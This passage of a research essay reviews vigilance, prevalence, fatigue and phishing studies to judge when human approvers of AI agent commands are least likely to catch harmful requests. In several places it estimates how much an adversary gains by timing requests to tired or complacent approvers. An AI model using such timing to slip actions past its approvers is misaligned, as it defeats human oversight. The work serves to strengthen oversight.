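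The psychologist John Swets estimated from studies up to 1977 that where d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. If an approver starts with d′ = 2 and c = 0, and d′ falls to 1.6 while the false-alarm rate stays at 16%, the hit rate drops from 84% to 73%. This is close to the fall in the clock test.

See and colleagues also separated sensory judgements, such as brightness, from judgements about symbols, such as digits. This matters for approval requests, which consist of text. At event rates between 5 and 60 a minute, they found these patterns:

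| Judgement | Predicted loss of sensitivity as events speed up |
|---|---|
| Sensory, compared with memory | Rises from near 0 to about 1.0 |
| Symbolic, everything on display | Rises from near 0 to about 0.5 |
| Sensory, everything on display | Shrinks modestly |
| Symbolic, compared with memory | Shrinks modestly |

Fifty prompts in half an hour is fewer than two a minute. At that pace, users who can see their instruction and the proposed command side by side should keep their sensitivity. Users who have to remember what they authorised are making a symbolic judgement against memory, and the meta-analysis by See and colleagues gives no sign that a slow pace helps with those judgements. Both conclusions extrapolate beyond the slowest rates in the meta-analysis, but they favour showing the user's original instruction next to the command.

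### Lost sensitivity or a raised criterion?

David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued in 2016 that much of this apparent loss of sensitivity was an artefact of the very low false-alarm rates in modern vigilance experiments, which can make a raised criterion look like lost sensitivity.

For example, suppose an observer's true d′ stays at 4 while the criterion rises from 1 to 1.5. The hit rate falls from 84% to 69%, and the true false-alarm rate falls from 0.13% to 0.02%. With 200 non-signals in each period, the observer will probably raise no false alarms in either. Analysts commonly count zero as half a false alarm, which gives a rate of 0.25% in both periods. Measured d′ then falls from 3.8 to 3.3, although sensitivity has not changed, and the measured criterion rises by only half the true amount.

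To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues asked online volunteers to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. One group saw only ordinary objects as the other words, while another group also saw lures, the names of animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. When the researchers analyzed all the words, sensitivity seemed to fall over time in both groups. When they compared targets only with lures, the criterion rose and sensitivity did not fall.

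Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues raised several objections in reply, in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*. Very low false-alarm rates distort estimates of both the criterion and sensitivity, so such rates cannot prove that only the criterion changed. Adding lures creates three kinds of item instead of two, and an observer might use one threshold to separate objects from animals and another to separate lures from targets. The experiment lasted only 12 minutes, and volunteers did it wherever they liked, with no control over distractions.

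Two of the critics, Hancock and Szalma, later greatly weakened that last objection. In *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019), they gave the word task to 130 people in a laboratory and obtained similar results with nonparametric and corrected measures.

Other evidence supports each side in part. In a large study by Luna and colleagues, sensitivity fell only in participants whose false-alarm rates started near zero, as expected if Thomson is right. But Jane Mackworth and Taylor's volunteers lost sensitivity even though they raised many false alarms in most conditions. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that the artefact is real but doesn't justify rejecting all losses of sensitivity, which seems right. For approval requests, the lure experiment deserves extra weight because its volunteers judged the meaning of words rather than the brightness of a light. It suggests that approvers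 who let more through after a while may still be able to recognise a harmful request.

### Lapses and the difference between watching and answering

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the observer attends to every item, but people sometimes look away or think about something else. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated these lapses from changes in sensitivity and criterion by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people reported it. Lower sensitivity makes the resulting curve less steep, and a higher criterion moves it sideways. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because a person who is not attending misses even an obvious signal.

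Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021) repeated the experiment online in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, with people judging the gap between two marks. The team then tried a task closer to office work in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. Volunteers imagined they were security officers and saw four three-digit readings of network activity every 1.5 seconds. Readings averaged 490 for normal activity and 510 for malicious activity, which occurred 20% of the time.

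A laboratory in California used a different design, which *Beyond detection rate* had recommended because it produces a quick decline. Volunteers watch a stream of images and look for the few that stay on screen slightly longer than the rest. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025), they responded only to the long images. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), they labeled every image as short or long.

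| Task | Study | Sensitivity | Criterion | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual signals, 99 people | McCarley and Yamani | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| Gap between marks, 129 people | Gyles and colleagues, 2021 | Weak evidence of a fall | Rose | Rose |
| Network readings, 180 people | Gyles and colleagues, security task | Improved slightly | No change | Rose |
| Long images only, 56 people | Skinner and colleagues, 2025 | Fell | Rose | Not separated |
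| Every image labelled | Skinner and colleagues, 2026 | No clear change | Rose | Missing answers rose |

Lapses rose in every experiment that tested for them, and the criterion rose in four of the five experiments. The results for sensitivity were less consistent than those for lapses or the criterion.

The distinction between lapses and the criterion matters because failing to respond has different effects in a vigilance test and at an approval gate. A volunteer whose mind wanders during the clock test fails to report the skip, which counts as a miss, whereas an agent at a gate does not act until the approver responds. A lapse is dangerous at a gate only when the approver clicks "allow" without reading. The declines in detection measured in the laboratory therefore probably overstate the danger at a gate that blocks the action, though they apply more directly to someone who watches an agent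 work and must step in to stop it. The image-labelling experiment is the closest match to a gate because every item required an answer. The criterion still rose there, and the growing number of missing answers did not explain the rise.

In the security task, the estimated lapse rate rose only from about 5% to 7% over 12 minutes, and the hit rate fell by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change. If an approver refused 84% of the harmful requests they read and approved everything during lapses, the same rise in lapses would lower the share of harmful requests they refuse from about 80% to 78%.

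Other experiments with symbols found much larger falls in detection. Gyles and colleagues cite one by Claypoole and colleagues in which people judged pairs of digits. The hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. At most 2% of the items were signals, compared with 20% in the security task. In an older set of experiments by Joel Warm and colleagues, at most 10% of the items were signals, and several versions showed falls of 10 points or more between 20-minute blocks. Detection rose over time when the rule for spotting a signal was more complex, but a later team could not reproduce that rise. The tasks differed in too many ways to isolate the cause of the larger falls. Still, harmful approval requests are rare, so the security task's small fall may understate how much detection drops among people approving AI actions.

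### Why detection falls

Explanations of the vigilance decrement matter for timing because they imply different moments when attention is weakest. According to resource theory, sustained attention uses up a limited mental supply faster than a person can restore it. Grier et al. (2003) cite evidence that people rate watching as hard mental work, although researchers had long treated it as easy and blamed the decline on boredom. Fraulini and colleagues add that blood flow in the brain slows during a watch, and slows more in tasks that require comparison with memory. Blood flow might also slow because people are trying less hard, so the change does not prove that a supply has run low. Resource theory does not easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, since a short conversation should not restore a depleted supply. It also does not easily explain why people's estimates in the security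 task became slightly more accurate over time.

A rival account is that people keep their capacity for attention but their minds wander to other thoughts. The average lapse rate in the security task was about 6%, close to the share of occasions on which volunteers in another study reported mind-wandering. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the match could be a coincidence, though it fits the steady appearance of lapses across experiments.

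People may also be adjusting sensibly to how often signals appear. James Deese proposed in 1955 that observers keep a running estimate of how common signals are. Volunteers often practise with frequent signals, start the real watch expecting too many, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Angus Craig re-analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found that this adjustment explained much of the rise in the criterion. Fraulini and colleagues reply that Craig regarded the adjustment as a by-product of poor training, which would make it less relevant to experienced observers. It may be very relevant to new users of a coding agent, because someone who starts out wary and then sees hundreds of harmless prompts has good reason to become less suspicious.

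The security task was an exception. The share of malicious items fell from half in practice to a fifth in the real test, which should have raised the criterion, but the criterion did not rise. Gyles and colleagues suggest that volunteers could hold it steady because the instructions gave them a number, 500, to remember. A written rule about what to refuse, such as any command that deletes files outside the project folder, might also help an approver keep a steady criterion, although none of these experiments tested that.

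If depletion is the main cause, the approver is weakest after long unbroken work. If the main cause is drifting thoughts, weak moments are scattered and hard for others to predict, which limits an adversary's ability to time requests. If it is expectation, the approver is weakest after a long run of harmless requests, regardless of the hour. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation covers every case and that several often operate together. An organisation therefore cannot infer an approver's weak moments from hours worked alone.

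### Rare targets

Rarity also increases misses in tasks where people set their own pace, as approvers usually do. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1 picture in 100 did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect. The volunteers also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

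Wolfe and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated X-rays of luggage in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), and traced it to a change in criterion, with no loss of sensitivity. On that account, the rise in misses from 7% to 30% corresponds to an increase in c of about 0.95. The formula for the best criterion gives a larger increase, about 1.5 for a searcher with d′ = 3 when prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, however the two errors are weighted. The volunteers were therefore not obviously careless, since they moved their threshold in the direction that the odds justified.

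The effects of rare targets and time on task can also combine. In 1969, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained a larger disc. Hit and false alarm rates were both lower when targets were rarer. People's criterion for reporting a target also rose during the session, more so when targets were rare, while their sensitivity stayed the same. A change in criterion does not explain the whole effect in every experiment. Skinner and colleagues varied the share of long images between 10% and 20% and found that sensitivity was lower when long images were rarer.

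People's expectations about how often a signal appears can persist after the rate changes. The National Academies cite several studies in which people trained with frequent signals later detected more of them than people trained with rare signals, regardless of the later rate. An approver who has used an agent for months without incident may likewise still need strong evidence to judge a request harmful after moving to a project where harmful requests are more common.

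The prevalence effect probably carries over to approval requests better than the vigilance decrement does. It appears in self-paced decisions that require an answer every time, and its likely causes, a raised threshold and a shorter search, apply to reading a command as well as to searching a picture. The size of the effect is less certain. In practice, harmful requests are probably much rarer than 1 in 100, which would strengthen the effect, but a clearly written warning may be easier to notice than a tool in a cluttered picture.

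Rarity lowers detection all day, so an adversary benefits from it without having to choose when to act. If tiredness reduces detection further, it does so from an already lower level.

### Sleep loss and the body clock

Sleep researchers often use the psychomotor vigilance task to measure the effect of tiredness. A timer starts at unpredictable moments, and the person presses a key as fast as possible to stop it. A response that takes at least half a second counts as a lapse. The task needs almost no learning and usually takes ten minutes or less. According to *The vigilance decrement*, both partial and total sleep loss have moderate to large effects on performance, even in three-minute versions. Sleep loss can also make performance decline faster during a watch.

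Sleep loss seems to harm reasoning less than simple attention. A 2010 meta-analysis of 70 articles, which the review cites, covered people who had gone without sleep for less than 48 hours. Lapses on simple attention tests worsened by about 0.78 standard deviations. Accuracy on reasoning tests worsened by only about 0.13, which could be due to chance. Reasoning tests hold people's interest and the fiftieth permission prompt may not, so the reasoning figure probably understates the effect on approvers. Still, the difference suggests that the greater risk is a tired approver not reading a request properly, and that they may judge it fairly well if they do.

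Time of day affects alertness separately from lost sleep, but the two effects are hard to separate in ordinary life because someone awake at four in the morning has usually been up for a long time. Dijk, Duffy and Czeisler (1992), in *Circadian and sleep/wake dependent aspects of subjective alertness and cognitive performance*, separated them by putting volunteers on a 28-hour day. The body clock cannot adjust to a day that long, so over several weeks the volunteers reached every point in its cycle after different lengths of time awake. Alertness and performance worsened with hours awake and were also poorest near the daily low in body temperature, which for most people falls in the last hours of a normal night's sleep.

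This effect probably affects approvers in some form, because it does not depend on watching a display or working at a fast pace. It is also the laboratory finding that best fits the idea of a weak hour, since it returns each day at a roughly predictable time. But the low point can come hours later in someone who naturally sleeps late than in an early riser, and a night worker's body clock often shifts only partly towards the new schedule, so local time is a rough guide to any one approver's state. A team on the same sleep schedule will tend to share a weak period, whereas approvers who live in different time zones or sleep at different times can cover for one another.

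## Professional checkers observed at work

Laboratory volunteers lose nothing by missing a signal, and most have practised only briefly. People who check for a living have years of practice and answer for their mistakes, so their records may be a better guide to approvers of AI actions. But records are harder to interpret than experiments. If difficult cases tend to come late in the day, a checker who is equally good at every hour will look worse in the afternoon. Many records also contain the checker's decision but not the correct one, so nobody can count hits and misses.

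### Radiologists reading mammograms

Breast screening avoids most of these problems. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) examined a year of mammograms (breast X-rays) from 46 English screening centres, covering about 1.07 million women and 360 expert readers. A reader decides whether to recall each woman for further tests, so recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm and failing to recall a woman with cancer is a miss. Screening found cancer in 8,761 women, and another 2,046 were diagnosed after symptoms appeared within three years. The researchers could therefore estimate misses as well as hits, although some of the later cancers probably grew after the screening.

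Readers' hit rate showed no clear change as they read as many as 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break, which took most of them more than two hours. They did recall fewer women and work faster as they went on.

| Women since the last break | Share recalled | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

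About 99 in 100 women had no cancer, so nearly all of the avoided recalls were false alarms. The researchers found that sensitivity (d′) held steady while the criterion (c) rose. They suggest that as a session goes on, readers end their searches sooner and require stronger evidence before recalling anyone. Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers responded to rare targets in much the same way.

A higher criterion normally reduces hits as well as false alarms. The false-alarm rate fell from 4.7% over the first 30 women of a working day to 3.5% beyond the 90th. If d′ stays the same and a reader starts by catching 81% of cancers, the share the whole programme caught, the formulas for d′ and c give a later hit rate of 77%, a relative fall of 5%. The English data are compatible with a fall of that size. Compounding the estimated change over 100 women gives a fall in cancer detection of about 4%, with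 a 95% confidence interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which radiologists detected 5% fewer cancers over the first 100 cases and raised 19% fewer false alarms. The two programmes may differ less than their conclusions suggest, because in both, experts seem to keep their ability to recognise cancer but become a little less ready to act on it.

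The screening service did not assign women to places on the list at random. But in part of the data, from a randomised trial of reading order, two readers went through the same list in opposite directions. Both recalled fewer women as they went on, so easier cases at one end of the list cannot explain the change. The pattern also held when the researchers separated sessions by length, so it does not come from quick, lenient readers taking fewer breaks.

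Breaks partly reset the criterion. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after breaks of 20 minutes or more. A break may likewise restore an approver's suspicion, but with more false alarms. If approvers were like these readers, an adversary who waited two hours would gain perhaps four percentage points, compared with the twelve-point difference between the first and last half-hours of Mackworth's watch.

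### Food inspectors later in the day

Food inspectors also become more lenient as they work, though the reason is less clear. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel analysed thousands of inspections in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, inspectors were likely to cite 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in the day. At that rate, they would cite about 9% fewer on a fourth visit than on a first. They also cited 5.1% fewer violations on visits that might keep them past the end of their shift.

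The inspectors followed ordinary work schedules, so a visit's place in the day could be linked to other differences between visits. Ibanez and Toffel's *Online Supplement* lists 5,328 first inspections of the day and 1,790 days on which an inspector made only one. Later visits therefore come only from busier days, when inspectors may be going to smaller or simpler premises, and a fair comparison has to allow for that.

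Citation counts also do not show how many violations each kitchen had, so they give neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports an estimate that better schedules could uncover hundreds of thousands of overlooked violations a year across the United States. That estimate treats the missing citations as real violations, which is plausible but hard to confirm from citations alone.

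Ibanez and Toffel also found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a business with poor compliance. This suggests a shift in the criterion, since one dirty kitchen is unlikely to improve an inspector's ability to judge the next but could easily make the inspector stricter. The drop in citations near the end of a shift looks more like haste, since an inspector who wants to go home can finish sooner by examining less or writing up less. Approvers have the same motive to hurry at the end of a working day.

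### Drug approvals before holidays and year-ends

Drug regulation is closer to an approval gate, because a lenient decision lets a possibly harmful product through. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. December accounted for 19% of them, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also bunched in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries, but neither holiday had that effect elsewhere. None of these dates was a formal deadline. The researchers think regulators try to finish pending decisions before a natural stopping point.

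Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The estimates from American and European data are similar, but the American one is only about twice its standard error, so the true size is uncertain. The difference was larger in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December. Drugs approved at month-ends also had more reported adverse effects, as did American drugs approved just before Thanksgiving.

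Review end dates were not random, but Cohen and colleagues found no sign that regulators had left the hardest cases until last. Drugs approved in December were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target, and the American results held after the researchers controlled for disease, market size and priority status.

They also considered whether companies timed their applications to get a hurried review. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide ordinary applications within ten months and priority ones within six, so a company hoping for a December decision would apply in February or June. Drugs submitted in those months had no more adverse effects than others. Companies could predict when reviews would be hurried and had a reason to exploit it, but the data give no evidence that they did. This may be because reviews often end before or after the target date, which would make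 it hard to aim for a particular month.

Reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure of a drug's safety, because many effects go unreported and popular drugs get more reports when more people take them. A good drug that regulators rejected has no safety record. Cohen and colleagues also lacked the dates of rejections, so they could not calculate what share of applications regulators approved in December. More approvals together with more harm suggest a raised criterion, though lower sensitivity could contribute too. Reviewers also set doses and warnings, so a hurried review can make even a good drug more dangerous. The extra harm does not prove that the December decisions were worse overall. If regulators are too strict for the rest of the year, some of the extra approvals may have helped patients, and the study could not measure those benefits.

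Formal deadlines seem to have similar effects. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that American drug approvals clustered just before official review deadlines, and that those drugs later had more safety problems. Cohen and colleagues cite two other analyses that cast doubt on how robust the earlier evidence on deadlines was.

Hurried regulators have reasons to approve drugs rather than reject them. Cohen and colleagues point out that the number of approvals is visible immediately, while harm may take years to appear and nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevented. Companies and patients also press for approval. A user who approves an AI agent's commands faces a similar imbalance.

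### Parole rulings and meal breaks

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) is the best-known field study of tired decision-makers, but also the least reliable. It analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on requests from prisoners, mostly for parole. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Within each session, the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero, then returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where they are.

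That drop from 65% to 5% is enormous, equal to about 1.96 standard deviations according to Glöckner's *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016). In *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (Nautilus, 2017), the psychologist Daniël Lakens compares this to the difference in height between Dutch men and women. He argues that if hunger affected judgement that strongly, everyone would already know, and nobody would schedule surgery just before lunch. By contrast, an experiment on mental depletion in 23 laboratories, which Glöckner cites, found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the drop comes from how Danziger and colleagues drew their graph, which covers the first 95% of cases in each session. With only the first 80%, the fall is about 45 percentage points rather than 60.

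Glöckner also showed how a judge who never tires could produce much of the pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. If a judge prefers to end a session early rather than start a case that would run into the break, the last rulings before a break will be mostly unfavourable, because with five minutes left only 12% of favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. In Glöckner's simulations, this produced a steep decline in favourable rulings even though the order of cases had no effect on any decision. This explanation depends on judges guessing how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Without that foresight, the simulated decline shrank to about 15 percentage points.

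It is also unclear how the order of prisoners was set. Danziger and colleagues wrote that it depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Critics who interviewed people involved in the hearings concluded that prisoners without lawyers usually went last, and these prisoners win parole less often. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) cites officials who said that the prison service set the order at random.

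Two of the original researchers took part in that later study, which used 804 newly collected parole rulings from the same setting. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 60% to about 30%, half the original drop. Prisoners with lawyers were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole, other things being equal. Even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and no late one did, that would explain only 18 of the 30 points. The fall also persisted when Meier and colleagues left out the last case of each session, and early cases were no longer than late ones. These results count against Glöckner's explanation for this data.

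The new study also followed prisoners until about 2013, and those who appeared later in a session returned to prison more often. Meier and colleagues conclude that refusing parole makes people more likely to reoffend, but the same pattern would appear if later prisoners were worse risks and the judges had noticed. The study's main estimate implies that parole cut the chance of returning to prison by 64 percentage points among prisoners whose release depended on their place in the order. That is hard to believe when parole typically removed a third of a sentence and the median sentence was 14 months. Eleven of twelve recorded characteristics were unrelated to a prisoner's place in the order, so later prisoners would have to be worse risks in some way the files did not record. Still, the size of the estimate makes such a difference more likely.

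The parole data cannot separate sensitivity from criterion. A drop in favourable rulings looks like a change of threshold, but reoffending is a poor measure of whether each ruling was right, because the ruling itself may affect it. The direction of the change is also hard to reconcile with a general theory of tired checkers, since late-session judges refused more requests while hurried drug regulators approved more. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* makes the related criticism that researchers can easily use fatigue to explain a result in either direction once they have seen it. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* has a better design for this question, because a bank's software assigned loan cases to credit officers in effectively random order, and later repayments helped show whether the riskiness of applications varied with the time of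 day.

### Why experts may hold up better than approvers

Radiologists' steady performance has several possible explanations, and approvers share only some of the conditions behind it. One possible explanation is that a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, whereas Mackworth's pointer skipped once and moved on. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study in which 22 airport baggage screeners controlled the timing of each image, and their performance showed a clear decline only when the workload was high. Approvers also control their own timing, but a user in a hurry may not take the time the prompt allows.

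Screening readers also choose when to take breaks, and many go through several lists in one sitting. A user who approves commands one at a time has much less control over timing, because prompts often arrive while they are busy with something else.

Training probably also helps. Readers in the English programme must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. Experts can sometimes sense that an image is abnormal within a quarter of a second, so they may lose little by searching for less time. But skill may not be enough without real consequences. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six radiology experiments with an unusually high share of abnormal images, and the 2024 study cites it as experimental evidence of a decline. Readers in an experiment know that no patient depends on their answer.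 Most approvers face real consequences, but many have no training in recognising dangerous commands.

A larger difference is that screening readers get more feedback. About one in 100 women screened has cancer, so a reader sees roughly 50 cancers a year. Follow-up tests show which recalls were false alarms, and the cancer registry informs screening centres of cancers found later. An approver may go for years without knowingly seeing a harmful request, let alone learning that they missed one. Two experts also examine every woman's mammograms, and arbitration settles disagreements, while a user at a permission prompt usually decides alone.

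The mammogram study measured how experts perform when the difficulty of cases is unrelated to their state of mind. Unlike a tumour, an adversary could wait until a reviewer is tired to submit a harmful action, and could make that action look harmless.

Approvers' incentives are more like those of drug regulators than those of radiologists. Drug regulators had expert staff and months for each review, yet their approvals still surged in December. An approver who wants to finish a project before a release or a holiday has the same reason to say yes, even when well rested.

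## How fraudsters, intruders and polluters use timing

Radiologists and drug regulators mostly judge cases whose timing doesn't depend on how alert they are. Office workers who read email also face senders who want to deceive them and can choose when to send their messages. Evidence about such adversaries bears on both when people are most easily fooled and when adversaries strike. These times may differ, because people may be careless at an hour when few fraudsters are active, and fraudsters may favour an hour for other reasons, such as their own working day.

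### How well people recognise phishing

Phishing uses fraudulent messages to get people to click or reveal a password. The recipient's decision resembles an approver's. Declining to act on a fake message is a hit, acting on it is a miss, and rejecting a genuine message is a false alarm.

Canfield et al. (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, ran two online experiments that separated deciding whether an email was phishing from deciding what to do with it. Participants behaved cautiously but remained vulnerable, mainly because they were not good at telling phishing from genuine emails (low sensitivity, d′) rather than because they were too willing to treat emails as genuine (a lenient criterion, c). The criterion varied, with people who expected worse consequences from a mistake less willing to treat emails as genuine and more confident people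 more willing. Telling participants how common phishing was in the test did not noticeably change their performance, much as Mackworth's warning about extra signals had no effect on people watching the clock.

*Signal Detection Theory (SDT) Is Effective for Modeling User Behavior Toward Phishing* (2018) used a simulated inbox to compare ordinary phishing with spear-phishing, which targets a particular person or group. Participants identified spear-phishing with only 40% accuracy. Targeting brought the curves for fake and genuine emails closer together but did not change their spread, so the simple equal-spread version of the theory described the results well. The paper suggests that susceptibility mainly reflects abilities that are stable over time. If so, an adversary gains more from choosing the victim or tailoring the message than from choosing the hour. But the shape of the curves is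 only indirect evidence of that stability. A proper test would compare the same people at different hours.

### Time pressure and workload

Hurry makes people slightly worse at spotting phishing emails. Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, asked 224 university students and staff to judge 36 emails, half of them phishing. One group had five minutes, about eight seconds an email. The other worked at its own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes. Sensitivity, a measure of how well people told phishing from genuine emails, was 1.00 in the hurried group and 1.19 in the other. For someone with no bias towards either answer (c = 0), that difference lowers the share of phishing emails caught from 72% to 69%.

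Both groups found the task hard. On average, participants caught 67% of the fakes and wrongly suspected 31% of the genuine emails. They knew they were looking for phishing and could win money for accuracy. A hurried person at work is usually thinking about the request in an email, not whether the email is real, so time pressure may do more harm at work than it did in the study.

Evidence from real workplaces is weaker than it first appears. *Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links* (Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 397 staff at two American hospital networks and checked whether each had clicked on a simulated phishing email. Staff who felt more rushed and pressured were more likely to have clicked, while their stated intention to follow security policy made no detectable difference. But the link with workload was weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.16), and the full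 model explained only 4.4% of the variation in clicking. The analysis included only about 13% of the staff who received the survey.

The survey also came about six weeks after the phishing email and asked people how busy they generally felt, so it compares busier people with less busy ones. It cannot show whether the same person is more likely to click during a busy hour. An adversary could therefore use the result to decide whom to target, but not when to send the email.

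Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues varied workload directly in an experiment reported in *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility*. They gave 26 people the job of a temporary office worker organising an event. In a 30-minute session, each person handled 15 emails in one half and 30 in the other, with two phishing emails in each half. People spent an average of 11 seconds reading each email under the heavier load, compared with 21 under the lighter one. Yet only 8 people clicked on at least one phishing email under the heavier load, compared with 12 under the lighter one, a difference that could easily be chance.

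In each half, one fake used words that suited the task, such as "report" or "document", and the other was less relevant. The numbers of people who clicked were as follows:

| Type of fake | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the task | 11 | 8 |
| Less relevant | 5 | 0 |

Under the heavy load, people were significantly more likely to click on the relevant fake than on the less relevant one. Clicks on the relevant fake fell from 11 to 8, but busy people ignored the less relevant one. *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, a later paper by Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024), incorrectly describes the result as showing that load makes people fall for relevant fakes more often. The original researchers ran this comparison after seeing the main result and did not correct for multiple tests, so it is more a lead for further work than a finding.

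*Eyes on the Phish(er)* reports a larger experiment in which 115 people handled either 20 or 30 emails in 15 minutes. Each inbox contained the same four fakes, written with the help of a language model and tailored to the task. People with 20 emails fell for 2.79 of the fakes on average and people with 30 fell for 2.60, again with no significant difference. The fakes were so convincing that only one person avoided all four, which left limited room for extra load to make things worse. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the work, although the group with 30 emails read faster. Participants later gave time pressure as a reason for their mistakes in 69 of 226 explanations. Since people with more time per email did no better, these explanations are a poor guide to the cause.

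In *Eye Tracking Study to Analyze Context Encoding During Phishing Decision Making*, Xu and Rajivan (2026) had 48 students solve either 2 or 20 counting puzzles before deciding what to do with 50 emails. The extra puzzles, meant to tire the students, made the work feel more demanding but had no detectable effect on sensitivity or criterion. Between the first and second halves of the emails, the criterion rose from 0.79 to 0.90, just short of statistical significance. For a reader with d′ = 1, a rise of that size would lower the hit rate from 39% to 34%. Sensitivity stayed steady between the two halves, as it did over time in several of the laboratory vigilance experiments.

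Conflicting results are common in this field. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed 45 phishing studies and found that researchers had paid the least attention to the reader's circumstances at the time. Two studies in the review linked a heavy email load to worse decisions, while another found that people with more email were less susceptible to phishing. The results may differ partly because researchers count different things as workload, such as a full inbox, a feeling of being rushed or a set of puzzles. A full inbox can protect people by making them skip messages.

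Busy email users often leave doubtful messages unread, which protects them and has little consequence. An approver who ignores a prompt stops the agent's work, and nearly every prompt concerns a task the approver wants done. Permission prompts are therefore more like the relevant fake emails, which busy people kept reading and clicking. Workload may affect approvers more than the small effects in phishing experiments suggest, though none of these experiments measured that.

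### The hour a message arrives

Much of the data on phishing and time of day comes from companies that sell security training. Quinkert, Degeling and Holz analysed 429,418 simulated phishing emails that one such company sent to staff at 77 client organisations (*Spotlight on Phishing*). Clicks were most frequent in the morning and after lunch, and declined from Monday to Friday. Quinkert and colleagues note that people deal with much of their email at those times, which could explain the pattern without any change in how carefully they read.

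Click counts can make the wrong hour look more dangerous. Suppose 80 employees open a fake message at nine in the morning and 10% of them click, while 20 open it at nine in the evening and 25% click. The morning produces eight clicks and the evening five, even though each evening reader is two and a half times as likely to be fooled. The right measure of carefulness at a given hour is the share of that hour's readers who click.

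A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, worked with a German university hospital that sent simulated phishing to 7,044 staff accounts. The researchers randomly divided each of four staff groups into 12 subgroups, each of which received a different email. The emails varied in ten features, including whether they arrived on Monday or Friday and in the morning or afternoon. The trial measured whether recipients typed something into a fake login page and submitted it, and about 26% did.

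The table gives the differences in percentage points. "Unclear" marks differences that could be due to chance.

| Staff group | Morning compared with afternoon | Friday compared with Monday |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | +5.6 | +2.7 |
| Medical | +13.5 | −0.2 (unclear) |
| Nursing and functional services | +0.9 (unclear) | +6.0 |
| Administration and IT | +2.4 (unclear) | +3.7 (unclear) |
| Other staff | +10.3 | +0.4 (unclear) |

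An email sent in the morning succeeded with roughly 29% of staff, and one sent in the afternoon with about 23%. This difference is similar in size to the effect of the email's content. Threatening a loss instead of offering a gain added 6.7 points, and a message about payroll did 5.5 points better than one about an email account.

Random assignment rules out the possibility that more gullible staff happened to receive the morning emails. But the percentages include people who never opened the email, so they don't show that staff read less carefully in the morning. More staff may simply check their inbox then. Nurses, who work at the bedside and check email less often, showed almost no difference between morning and afternoon.

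The day an email arrives is an even weaker guide to the day someone falls for it. Tolsdorf and colleagues found that emails sent on a Friday fooled a second burst of people about 72 hours later, when staff returned after the weekend, so some of the "Friday effect" came from mistakes made on Monday.

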